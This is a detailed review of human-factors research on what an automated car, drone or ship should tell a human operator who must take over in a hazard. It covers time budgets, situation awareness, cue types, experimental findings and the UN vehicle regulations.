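# What to tell a human operator who must take over from an automated system in a hazard

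## What a person faces when an automated system hands over a hazard

A handover is the passing of control, or of one decision, from an automated system to a person. Many handovers are routine, as when a self-driving car nears its motorway exit and the driver takes the wheel for the last few miles. The difficult ones come when a car, drone or ship meets a hazard that its software cannot deal with. The operator is the person who must then intervene, perhaps a driver, a pilot, a ship's officer or a supervisor at a distant desk, and may have only seconds to act. A takeover request is the signal that tells the operator to take control. It can be as simple as a chime or a buzz in the seat, but designers can add information, such as a description of the danger or advice on what to do about it. It is not obvious that more information helps an operator in a hurry, so researchers in human factors,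 the study of how people work with machines, have tested such additions, mostly in driving simulators.

A car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h while its driver reads a book. A lorry has stopped ahead in the same lane. The automated system can brake and keep its lane but cannot change lanes at this speed, so it issues a takeover request 240 metres before the lorry, which leaves just under eight seconds. Another car is approaching from behind in the lane to the left at 140 km/h. It is 40 metres back and will draw level in about five seconds. If the driver swerves left at once, the two cars may well collide. Waiting for the other car to pass leaves about three seconds for the lane change. Braking early is probably the best choice, though it means stopping or crawling on a motorway with traffic behind. If the driver does nothing, the system will start braking after four seconds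 and stop in its lane. This is its fallback manoeuvre, meant to reduce the risk when nobody takes over. A driver who had been watching the road would already know most of this, but this driver was reading and has to find it out after the request.

Whether the driver should have been reading depends on the level of automation. The levels usually come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering document that numbers them from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it the whole time, so reading is misuse. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within stated conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, after which the system can go on driving "for at least several seconds". At Level 4 the system must be able to bring the car to a safe state without human help.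 The lorry case belongs to Level 3. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves where there is a clear hard shoulder, but the level does not guarantee this, so a driver cannot count on it.

A driver reading at 110 km/h is travelling somewhat faster than the Level 3 systems sold by German makers allow. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW's system worked up to 60 km/h and Mercedes's, now paused, up to 95 km/h. But the speed is realistic for the next round of cars. In Beijing, the Xiangjie G9 has become the first model licensed for Level 3 road tests at 120 km/h, according to *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Volkswagen is testing in Hefei, aiming for deliveries in 2027, as Lambert reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

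Findings from cars apply only partly to remote pilots and ship's officers, because their tasks are different. A remote pilot feels no movement and hears no engine. Everything the pilot knows about the aircraft comes through cameras and instruments, after a delay on the link. The pilot may also be looking after several aircraft and must first work out which one is in trouble. A person who drives a car from outside it faces much the same task. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE calls this remote driving and does not count it as automation. A ship's officer usually has minutes to respond, because ships close on one another slowly, but must commit early because a large ship takes a long time to turn or stop. Often the automation keeps steering and the officer has a single decision to make, such as whether to alter course or slow down.

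### Why the operator starts behind

People who have only been watching an automated system, or not watching it, tend to cope worse when it fails than people who have been controlling it. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. They compared five levels of automation, listed in MITRE's *Lessons Lost*: the person did everything, the system made suggestions, the system acted with the person's consent, the system acted unless the person vetoed it, and the system did everything. When the expert system failed, the people who knew least about the current situation were also slower to decide. How much they knew depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought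 the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people take in information more thoroughly when they have to act on it than when they only see it.

Driving research points the same way as that navigation exercise. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, cites a meta-analysis by Young and Stanton of drivers who were supposed to be paying attention while their cars controlled speed automatically. When the vehicle in front braked suddenly, these drivers took about a second longer to brake than drivers without the automation, roughly doubling the normal response time. Automating the steering as well added another 0.3 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 40 metres in those 1.3 seconds.

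Drivers can still have trouble after their first response. Eriksson also cites a study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control, though the lack of any takeover request may have made things worse. In Eriksson's own simulator study, however, drivers who could take control in their own time, with no hazard ahead, kept their lane over the next 20 seconds about as well as they did in ordinary manual driving. Those who had been busy with another task took 1.6 seconds longer to take over. So a period of automation does not by itself seem to make people drive worse. Much of the harm comes from being hurried back into control, and a well-made cue may make up for the lack of time if it helps the driver catch up faster.

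### What the driver has to catch up on

The driver lacks situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the model that most of this research uses, which has three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. In the lorry case, perceiving means seeing the lorry and, in the mirror, the other car. Understanding means realising that the lorry is not moving and that the other car is gaining. Foreseeing means working out that the left lane will be blocked for about the next five seconds. A driver can manage the first level and fail at the others, since a stationary lorry seen from 240 metres looks much like a slow one.

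Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel within a second or two, before they understand the traffic around them. Such a fast response can look like success in an experiment that measures only takeover time, the interval between the takeover request and the first deliberate control input. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) reports an experiment that measured awareness directly. Thirty-four people watched video clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road. They judged the number of cars better after longer clips, with the improvement levelling off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. The driver in the lorry case has just under eight seconds, and has to use some of them to act.

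In a second experiment by Lu, thirty-two people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop in their own lane, and chose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and leaving the automation alone. When they had nine seconds to watch a hazardous scene, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. When they had one second, the hazard in front also kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror, so they knew less about the rest of the traffic than people who had watched a harmless scene, which is dangerous when a car is coming up from behind. They were sitting at a screen, expecting a question, with no book to put down and no car to control, so a real driver would probably do worse.

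Time limits awareness, and Endsley's model adds two more limits, attention and working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about). Workload is the share of this limited capacity that a task takes up. For the reading driver, it suddenly jumps from almost nothing to a great deal, because they must find the danger, check the mirrors, choose a response, get their hands and feet into place, and steer or brake. The capacity is partly separate for different senses. A display competes with the road for the driver's eyes, while a buzz in the seat hardly competes with either but can't carry much of a message. Anything the driver has to interpret still takes up some of the few seconds available for thinking.

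People short of time and capacity also make decisions differently. Eriksson borrows an account from Hollnagel and Woods in which a person under pressure stops planning and acts on whatever stands out most, "such as a dominating part of the Human-Machine Interface". If that is right, a prominent cue influences a driver more in an emergency than in calm conditions, and the driver may follow a display just because it stands out, whether or not that helps.

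### Four kinds of cue

A system can add four kinds of information to a bare takeover request. The table gives a possible wording of each for the lorry case, and the last column shows which part of the operator's work it relates to.

| Cue | What it contains | In the lorry case | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard cue | What the danger is, where it is and why the system cannot deal with it | "Stopped lorry in your lane, 240 metres. System cannot change lanes." | Acquiring and analysing information |
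| Suggested manoeuvre | The action that the system advises the operator to take | "Brake. Stay in lane." | Selecting a decision |
| Intended action | What the system is doing or will do next, including if the operator does not respond | "Car will brake to a stop in this lane in 4 seconds." | Carrying out the decision |
| Detection confidence | The stated probability that what the system reports is correct | "Lorry in your lane: 80% certain." | Qualifies the information acquired and analysed |

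In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine can do for a person into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They argued that designers should decide separately how far to automate each one, so a car can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. This division is useful for handovers because a system that can no longer carry out the right action may still be able to find the lorry or measure the gap in the next lane.

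Eriksson based an experiment on this idea, using a hazard very close to the lorry case. Twenty-five people sat in a simulator playing a game on a tablet while the car drove itself at 110 km/h towards a truck, tractor or moped doing 58 km/h. The takeover request came 12 seconds before the car would have hit it. Meanwhile, a column of cars was approaching in the left lane at 150 km/h. It was either about 160 metres back, which left room to change lane, or about 50 metres back, so that the driver had to brake. Every driver tried four displays. One only vibrated the seat. The other three added an image that seemed to be on the road: a sphere around the slow vehicle (acquiring), a green carpet in the free lane or a red barrier along a blocked one (analysing), or an arrow telling the driver to change lane or slow down (selecting).

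The set-up shows that a hazard cue can leave out what the driver needs to choose a response. The slow vehicle was the hazard in both versions of the scene, but the traffic behind determined whether to brake or steer. A sphere around the vehicle ahead doesn't show that traffic. The hazard cue in the table has the same weakness, since it describes the lorry accurately but omits the car in the left lane. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) proposes that the system act as a kind of co-driver that picks out every object relevant to the next few seconds, including hidden ones, and indicates what each requires of the driver. The paper reports no experiment and leaves open the hard questions of which objects count as relevant and how many of them a driver can absorb.

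The other cues fit the stages less neatly. In Eriksson's scheme, a system that issues a takeover request plays no further part in carrying out the action. But the car in the lorry case can still brake, and a driver who does not know this may brake or steer on a wrong expectation of what the car will do. Announcing the car's intended action gives the driver this information. It is one part of what researchers call transparency, the extent to which a system shows its state, reasons and predictions. Detection confidence does not belong to any stage. It helps the driver judge how much to rely on the other cues, but it also gives the driver one more thing to think about.

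All of these cues take up some of the driver's time or attention. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the hazard cue in the table takes over five seconds to say aloud. In that time the car travels about 170 metres, so the lorry, given as 240 metres away in the cue, is only about 70 metres away when the cue ends. The driver can read the same words faster on a display, but can't check the mirror while reading. "Brake" takes a fraction of a second to say and spares the driver most of the reasoning, provided that braking is the right response.

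Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, studied a related trade-off with twelve professional pilots in a flight simulation. The pilots tracked, monitored and fired at targets, and the computer did none, part or all of the targeting for them. Hancock concluded that automation can make performance worse if it changes the operator's load without reducing it. A cue can fail in this way if it replaces the work of looking at the road with the work of reading about it. Each of the four should therefore be judged by whether it saves the operator more mental work than it takes to read, compared with a plain takeover request and the same few seconds spent looking out of the windscreen.

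## Working out what the operator must decide and how much time there is

The first step is to list the decisions the operator has to make, because a cue can only save the operator work if the designer knows what that work is. Michon's 1985 model of driving sorts these decisions into three levels. The lowest is control, which means holding a speed and staying in lane, and experienced drivers do this without thinking. Above it are tactical choices, such as whether to brake or overtake, and strategic ones, such as which exit to take. Pampel, Large and colleagues argue in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* that a driver has to recover all three levels after a period of automation. In a hazard the tactical choices matter most, because the control skills are mostly automatic and the route can wait.

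For the lorry case, the list looks like this.

| Decision | What the driver needs to know | What a glance provides |
|---|---|---|
| Do I have to act, or will the car? | What the car will do if the driver does nothing, and when | Nothing |
| Brake or change lane? | Whether the lorry is moving, and whether the left lane will be clear for the next few seconds | A lorry ahead and, in the mirror, a car behind |
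| How hard to brake? | Distance to the lorry, own speed, gap to the traffic behind | Rough distances, and the speedometer reading |
| When to move left? | When the other car will have passed | Where the other car is now, but not how fast it is going |
| What then? | Whether the automation can resume, and the route | Little, but there is no hurry |

The driver will see the lorry on looking up, so announcing it adds little. A glance is less useful for learning what the car plans to do or how fast other vehicles are moving. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports that people in one of Lu's clip experiments needed 20 seconds or more to work out how fast the other cars were going relative to their own. The car's sensors can measure relative speeds in a fraction of a second. So the most useful thing to tell the driver in the lorry case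 may be that the car behind is gaining.

Drivers may also not look for this information themselves. The Department's own study put 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University, gave them things to do while the car drove itself, and tracked their eyes after a takeover request. They looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors. This evidence is limited because the situations called for a change of speed (slowing for roadworks, or speeding up as a traffic jam cleared) but never a change of lane. Still, it fits with Lu's finding that a hazard ahead keeps people from looking behind.

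For a remote supervisor, the list would start with which vehicle is in trouble. For a ship's officer, it would start with how late a turn can begin and still avoid the hazard.

### From the request to steady driving

After the takeover request, the driver has to look up, scan the traffic, decide what to do, get hands and feet into place, act, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, since the driver can move a foot to the pedal while checking a mirror. Researchers seldom time the steps separately, but there are rough figures for most of them.

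Looking up takes little time if there is nothing to put down. In a study by Du and colleagues, drivers who had been watching a film on a dashboard tablet turned their attention to the road in under two seconds. At the London site of the Department for Transport study, people with nothing to do took control an average of 3.1 seconds after the request, while magazine readers took 4.3 seconds. Putting the magazine down and getting one's bearings therefore added about 1.2 seconds.

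Scanning is hard to time because it has no clear end. People can get the gist of a scene within a second, but Lu's experiments showed that they need many more seconds to rebuild the layout of the traffic. Deciding is even harder to time, but comparing responses in light and dense traffic gives indirect evidence. Körber and colleagues gave drivers seven seconds' notice at 120 km/h. Younger drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. Their hands had no further to move in dense traffic, so they presumably spent the extra 0.9 seconds looking and choosing.

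Drivers take about the same time to get their hands to the wheel whatever the situation, which suggests that the movement is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, therefore measures takeover time up to the first deliberate input rather than to when the hands reach the wheel. Researchers usually define that input as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

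By this kind of measure, drivers are fairly quick on average. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review draws on, covered 520 sets of takeovers and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four car makers reported 1,143 takeovers with an average of only 1.14 seconds, but these were in test cars, whose drivers had good reason to watch the road.

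A system designed around the average takeover time will also give many drivers too little time, because most takeovers are fast but some take much longer. The slowest person in the Department's study, who was reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds, and a few people with nothing to put down took as long as 15. They were not in danger, and the researchers had told them to take control when they felt ready and safe, within 30 seconds, so some were probably just being careful. Because of that instruction, the 4.3-second average is a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading would respond in an emergency.

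Many people also took control before they had put aside what they were doing. Only 12% of the London participants who had been playing Tetris on a handheld phone had stopped and put the phone away when they began to drive, compared with 90% of magazine readers. About one in six London participants never reached the right speed for the roadworks or the clearing traffic, which suggests that they had taken control without understanding why they needed to.

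Steadying the car takes longer than any other part of taking over. Pampel and colleagues had sixteen drivers sit in an automated car in a 40 mph traffic jam, either playing Tetris on a tablet or not, and then handed them control with either 5 or 50 seconds' notice. The jam cleared just before the handover, and the drivers could not take control early. With the short notice, drivers who had not been playing needed up to 25 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane. Surprisingly, those who had been playing did not have this problem. The researchers suggest that the game may have kept people alert, or that the idle drivers had been turning the wheel to try to switch the automation off. With sixteen people, it is hard to choose between these explanations.

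After 50 seconds' notice, the drivers reached open-road speed sooner, averaging 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph with shorter notice. Longer notice seems to help people more with the tactical choice, in this case to speed up, than with steering.

### How long the time budget should be

The time budget is the time from the takeover request to the moment the car would reach the hazard at its current speed. Researchers have most often used seven seconds. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and find that these exceeded drivers' typical takeover time by six seconds on average. They call this surplus the takeover buffer. The driver has to complete the manoeuvre within it, and any time left over makes the takeover less stressful.

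In eight of the eleven listed studies, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one the researchers had tried. A study that compares four seconds with seven and recommends seven shows that four is too short, but not that seven is enough. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In one of the listed studies, by Wu and colleagues, the average takeover time rose from 2.1 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.5 seconds with an eleven-second budget. Designers therefore can't use fast takeover times recorded under pressure to determine how long people need to understand the scene.

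If the time budget is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak, and then decline slowly, but they did not fit this curve to data. The evidence for the decline is mixed. Yin and Pan found that older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

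In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the same team (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tried to measure the best buffer directly. In a simulator, 57 people did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h towards a collision in its lane. The request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have hit it, and the driver then had to change lane. Each person did this nine times, with varying traffic and task difficulty. Nobody crashed. Drivers with five or six seconds left after taking control were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked the most gently.

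The experiment does not show that designers should aim for a buffer of five or six seconds. Every driver had the same seven-second budget, so a driver with a six-second buffer was one who had responded within about a second. Such people may be better drivers, or may have faced an easier scene, and either would make their takeovers look good. The experiment also could not test buffers of seven seconds or more. In an earlier study, Li and colleagues deliberately set the buffer at three, four, five or six seconds, and drivers liked four best.

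The drivers' own preferences are perhaps more useful. After each takeover they moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues used these answers to derive a rule that predicts the driver's takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule's average error in matching the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds, though no one has yet driven with it. Awkwardly, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 would get only 8.40.

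For a driver reading a magazine who takes 4.3 seconds, the rule gives 9.6 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 110 km/h covers about 290 metres in that time, which is 50 metres more than the driver in the lorry case has.

Traffic affected drivers far more than the memory task did. As traffic increased from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, drivers felt more pressed for time, braked harder and steered more sharply. A harder memory task made them less satisfied but did not significantly change how sharply they braked or steered. If a system can give drivers more notice for only one reason, that reason should probably be heavy traffic.

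### How much information fits

At 110 km/h a car covers 30.6 metres a second, so the lorry is roughly 7.9 seconds away. The physical steps of taking over and the manoeuvre use some of that time, and the designer can use only the rest to give the driver information.

Braking takes a surprising share. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes steadily at a rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise have covered in *v*/2*a* seconds. If *B* is the time budget and *p* the time for the physical steps, the time left for information is

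*B* − *p* − *v*/2*a*

Braking hard on a dry road gives a deceleration of about 8 metres per second squared and uses 1.9 seconds of the budget. Braking at half that rate is still firm, gives the traffic behind more time to react, and uses 3.8 seconds. Two seconds is a fair allowance for the physical steps if the operator was reading, with about one second to put the book down and another to get hands and feet into place. The table shows how many spoken words, at 150 a minute, or glances, at an assumed one second each, fit in the remaining time.

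| Time budget | Distance | Time left with a firm stop | Time left with a hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 92 m | None (2.8 s too short) | None (0.9 s too short) |
| 7.9 seconds (lorry case) | 240 m | 2.0 s: 5 words or 2 glances | 3.9 s: 10 words or 4 glances |
| 30 seconds | 917 m | 24 s: 60 words or 24 glances | 26 s: 65 words or 26 glances |

In the lorry case, the driver has time for about five words. "Brake. Lorry stopped. Left blocked." would fit, and the driver could check the road and a mirror while hearing it, as long as the words are immediately clear. The 13-word hazard cue in the earlier table would not fit even with a hard stop. A slower driver, who needs four seconds for the physical steps, has no time left if the stop is to be firm, so a longer message mainly helps quicker drivers, who need it least.

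The same arithmetic gives the deadline for each choice. A firm stop must begin within four seconds of the request, which is when the car's fallback manoeuvre begins, and a hard stop within just under six. The other car draws level after about five seconds, so a driver who waits for it to pass has roughly one second to check whether the lane is clear and start braking if it isn't. Waiting is therefore a poor plan, but a driver who has just looked up from a book can't be expected to work that out.

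Three seconds is too little time for any message. If the driver braked hard two seconds after the request, the car would still hit the lorry at about 76 km/h, whereas if the car braked hard at once, it would stop with more than 30 metres to spare. The car should therefore brake rather than request a takeover, and the driver needs at most an explanation afterwards. Liang and colleagues also leave such emergencies out of their adaptive scheme.

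Thirty seconds is enough for a driver to rebuild most of the scene unaided, so what the system should tell them is limited by what they can remember and what will still be relevant when they act. Information about traffic soon goes out of date. A car doing 140 km/h gains about 8 metres a second on one doing 110, so the vehicle that will be alongside in 25 seconds is now about 210 metres back, and the one now in the mirror will have passed. The system can describe the hazard at the start, but it should report whether the next lane is clear only when the driver is about to move into it.

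### What the rules fix

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, the first kind of Level 3 system to get international rules. According to the Department for Transport, the driver has at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before the car starts its fallback manoeuvre. The car must pause any film or game on its own screens as soon as it issues the request. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it if the driver does not respond.

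Ten seconds is close to what the preference rule gives for a magazine reader, but it is the time until the fallback starts, not the time until the hazard. A car that waits ten seconds and then brakes firmly to a stop travels about 420 metres from 110 km/h and about 200 metres from 60 km/h. A car on a fast motorway that first detects a lorry at 240 metres therefore cannot wait the full ten seconds and has to brake by itself. The Department found that some people took longer than ten seconds and was concerned about the limit as a result, although its participants did not know that there was one.

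A broader set of rules, UN Regulation 185, would cover automated driving systems in general, in cars, buses and lorries. The UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for it on 24 June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified member states on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the text relies more on the manufacturer's safety case (its documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will presumably have to make their own case that they give drivers enough time and information.

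China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, due to apply from 1 July 2027. The Chinese delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on a draft of the parallel global text and adds more detailed provisions.

Paragraph 6.2.2.1.4 of Regulation 185, the part most relevant to handovers, covers the information a user needs to take over. The Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance under which the car would have to present this information continuously. Their examples, in GlobalAutoRegs' summary, are ambient lighting, warning lights and a dashboard that changes colour. Such signals can show at a glance who is driving, so the takeover request can be a few words shorter, but they can't show that a car is coming up on the left. The guidance would add no new obligations, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation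 document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". Under the draft guidance, the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments are zones of this area, and looking at just one may be enough, depending on the situation. One zone would not be enough in the lorry case, because a driver who looked only through the windscreen would miss the other car.

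Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the same safety council have since asked for changes. GlobalAutoRegs lists their proposal among the papers for an October 2026 meeting. They want the check to cover several zones and to include an appropriate response from the driver. The car would keep control until the handover is complete and release it gradually, and an early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover. If there is too little time for a handover, they want the car to go straight to its fallback manoeuvre. The three-second calculation leads to the same recommendation.

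## Describing the hazard: what it is, where it is and why the system cannot handle it

A driver who has time to hear only about five words can't be told everything about a hazard. The three parts of a hazard cue (what the hazard is, where it is and why the system is handing over control) help with different decisions, and each is redundant in some scenes.

| Content | What it helps the driver decide | When the driver doesn't need it |
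|---|---|---|
| Identity | How the hazard will behave, and so how hard to brake | A glance shows both what it is and how it is moving |
| Location | Where to look first, and which way not to steer | It is straight ahead, where the driver will look anyway |
| Reason for the handover | Which parts of the driving the car can no longer do | The hazard is obviously the reason, or the driver would do the same thing without knowing it |

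Few experiments test these three kinds of information separately. Most add a picture or message that combines two of them or includes advice. For example, Eriksson's green carpet showed both where the traffic was and which way to go.

### Why the system is handing over

The reason given for a takeover can be the cause of the failure, such as a faulty camera, or its consequence, such as the car no longer being able to detect the lane lines. One simulator experiment compared the two. Twenty people aged 22 to 29 sat in a Level 3 car that drove itself through a city at 50 km/h while they did something else. A sensor then failed 100 to 150 metres before a junction, about 7 to 11 seconds away, and a screen in the middle of the dashboard showed a takeover request. The driver had to turn left, turn right or go straight on, following a route on the same screen. Each person did this four times: with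 no explanation, with the cause, with the consequence, and with both.

The share of drivers who went the right way was 20% with no explanation, 35% with the cause, 70% with the consequence and 90% with both. Drivers also rated their situation awareness higher with any explanation than with none. The researchers think the consequence helped more than the cause because drivers didn't have to work out what a faulty sensor meant for the car.

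That is plausible, but following a route is an odd test of a takeover. A driver choosing among three directions without looking at the route would be right about a third of the time. The drivers who got no explanation, or only the cause, did about that well, so many of them had probably not read the route. Longer messages may have helped partly by keeping drivers' eyes on the screen that showed the route. The researchers could not check this because they did not track eye movements. Traffic was also light, so looking at the screen for longer was less risky than it would be on a busy road.

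Drivers can sometimes see for themselves why the car is handing over control. *Designing HMIs for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Aghaei, 2022), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compared two human-machine interfaces (HMIs) by showing twenty people videos from a Level 2 car. The simpler interface had a picture of the surrounding traffic, an icon and a beep. The richer one added a map, a progress bar, and written and spoken messages about what the car was going to do. In one video the car handed over control because it could not deal with an intersection, and in the other because it could not change lane.

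Before the lane change, 89% of the people with the richer display understood the reason, and nobody with the simpler one did. At the intersection, 40% understood it with the richer display and 60% with the simpler one, but with about ten people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Aghaei blames some of the confusion on a lane-change symbol that people didn't recognise. But people can also see an intersection for themselves, while nothing on an open motorway shows that a car needs to change lane, so the messages there gave them information they didn't already have.

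### Where the hazard is

Arabian, Goodridge and colleagues, in *Guiding drivers’ attention to the right place at the right time* (2026), tested location cues in a scene much like the lorry case. Forty-eight drivers supervised a Level 2 car doing 60 mph in the middle lane of a simulated motorway. The screen went blank for at least four seconds. When the picture returned, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead and a truck was coming past on one side, so the driver had to steer to the other. Just before or as the picture returned, a voice in the driver's headphones named the side the truck was on, named the free side, or said only "look".

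Drivers looked at the truck only slightly sooner when the voice told them which side it was on, after an average of 0.53 seconds compared with 0.58 seconds when it said "look". They also looked in the mirror on the truck's side less often, in about 11% of trials compared with 25%, presumably because they already knew what was there.

Arabian (2026) reports in *Guiding Drivers' Visual Attention during Transition from Vehicle Automation* that the same drivers steered sooner, chose the correct direction more often and swerved less sharply when the voice named either the truck's side or the free side. Skipping the mirrors did them no harm because the voice was never wrong, but a real system cannot be guaranteed to be right every time.

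*Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers' takeover performance* (Shi, Chai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern. Thirty students played Tetris in a Level 3 car that was travelling at 90 km/h when it came up behind a broken-down vehicle, with faster traffic approaching in the lanes on both sides. One group got a plain takeover request seven seconds ahead. The other group also saw a red marking for any side that was blocked and a green one for any side that was free. The drivers with the markings spent 6.5% of those seven seconds looking in their mirrors, compared with 12.4% for the others. They also braked and steered less sharply, with a peak acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared compared with 5.7. They took over about 0.3 seconds sooner, but that difference was just short of statistical significance. A green marking is partly advice on where to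 go, so the experiment can't show how much it helped just to tell drivers where the hazards were.

Designers who want drivers to keep using their mirrors can ask them to check for hazards before taking control. In *Rebuilding Drivers’ Situation Awareness During Take-Over Requests in Level 3 Automated Cars*, White, Large and colleagues (2019) had 49 experienced drivers make a simulated commute every day from Monday to Friday. Twenty-five of them got this guidance, and the rest got only the usual instructions about the controls. An unexpected emergency handover came on the fourth day. The drivers with the guidance checked their mirrors significantly more often.

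Some of White's drivers had also received detailed feedback from the system while the car was driving itself, and they were physically ready to drive sooner in the emergency. This feedback came before the hazard rather than with the takeover request, so it was not really a hazard cue, but it may have left those drivers with less to catch up on. Neither the guidance nor the feedback affected how well people controlled the car afterwards or how often they did something unsafe.

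A picture showing where a hazard is seems to add little when a sound already indicates its direction. In *Effect of Alert Presentation Mode and Hazard Direction on Driver Takeover*, Cortens, Nonnecke and Trick had 87 young drivers do Sudoku puzzles in a simulated self-driving car. The hazard was either roadworks ahead or an erratic driver veering in from the left or right, and participants had 2.5 seconds to avoid it. Everyone heard a buzz from the direction of the hazard. One group also saw a picture of their car, with a red mark on the side the danger was coming from, projected into their view of the road by a head-up display.

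Drivers shown the picture gripped the wheel 0.27 seconds sooner than drivers given sound alone. They then took just as long to respond to the hazard, and gripping the wheel sooner helps little if the driver still needs the same time to decide what to do. They took evasive action about as often (82% of the time, compared with 80% for sound alone). They scored five percentage points higher on questions about the traffic, but this could be chance.

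An earlier simulator study also found that directing attention did not help people to intervene. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) used lights to draw drivers' eyes to the right place outside a partly automated car. The lights helped drivers to detect hazards while they were supervising. When drivers had to intervene, however, the lights combined with a vibrating seat worked no better than sounds alone, and neither did a display behind the steering wheel. The researchers suspected that the lights and vibration together had annoyed people. A takeover request may also make drivers look at the road anyway, which would make the lights less useful.

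### Showing all the traffic

A system can draw every vehicle it detects, so that the designer doesn't have to choose what to describe. This approach did badly in an experiment reported in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025). Eighteen young drivers watched eight-second clips filmed from a car and pressed a key when they thought they should take over. Each clip included one of three simulated head-up displays. The first showed only lane lines and the driver's own car. The second redrew the surrounding traffic as a small moving picture, much like the screens in many new Chinese cars. The third used augmented reality to mark the real lanes and vehicles.

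In the most complex scenes, people whose display redrew every vehicle answered only about 24% of questions about the situation correctly. People with the plain display, which showed no vehicles, got 64% right, and those with augmented reality got 84%. In scenes of medium complexity, people with the redrawn traffic took 1.7 seconds to respond, about a second longer than people with augmented reality. Zhou and colleagues think the redrawn vehicles took extra mental effort to interpret. Only six people saw each combination of display and complexity, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap of 40 percentage points between the redrawn and plain displays is hard to dismiss.

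Aghaei's richer display had a similar drawback. It made the takeover request much clearer. Only one person in twenty missed it, compared with 13 on the simpler display. But people knew no more about the traffic around them, and they did significantly worse on one question about how many vehicles had passed through the intersection. Eight said the display held too much information, and ten objected to its position off to one side.

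*Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers' gaze behaviour*, a meta-analysis, found that directional cues guided drivers' eyes towards hazards. But when a visual display showed the direction, drivers also looked at the display more often and for longer. The effect on mirror checks varied with the type of cue and where it appeared.

### When the driver cannot see the hazard

These results may be mixed because a hazard cue helps most when the hazard is hidden or ambiguous. Drivers can see an obvious hazard faster than they can read about it, but they may miss a hidden one. In a simulator experiment with fifty people, drivers with four seconds' notice looked at 29% of the places where a hazard might have emerged, and those with six seconds' notice looked at 47%.

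Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing safety in conditionally automated driving*, compared overt hazards, which drivers can easily see, with covert ones, and varied whether the display added the hazard's direction and the time to collision to a plain warning. They recommend adding this information for covert hazards but giving only the warning for overt ones, where the extra detail may distract. This advice is a little stricter than their results, since more information improved takeovers and reduced workload overall. The case for leaving it out for overt hazards seems to rest on where drivers looked rather than on any worse driving.

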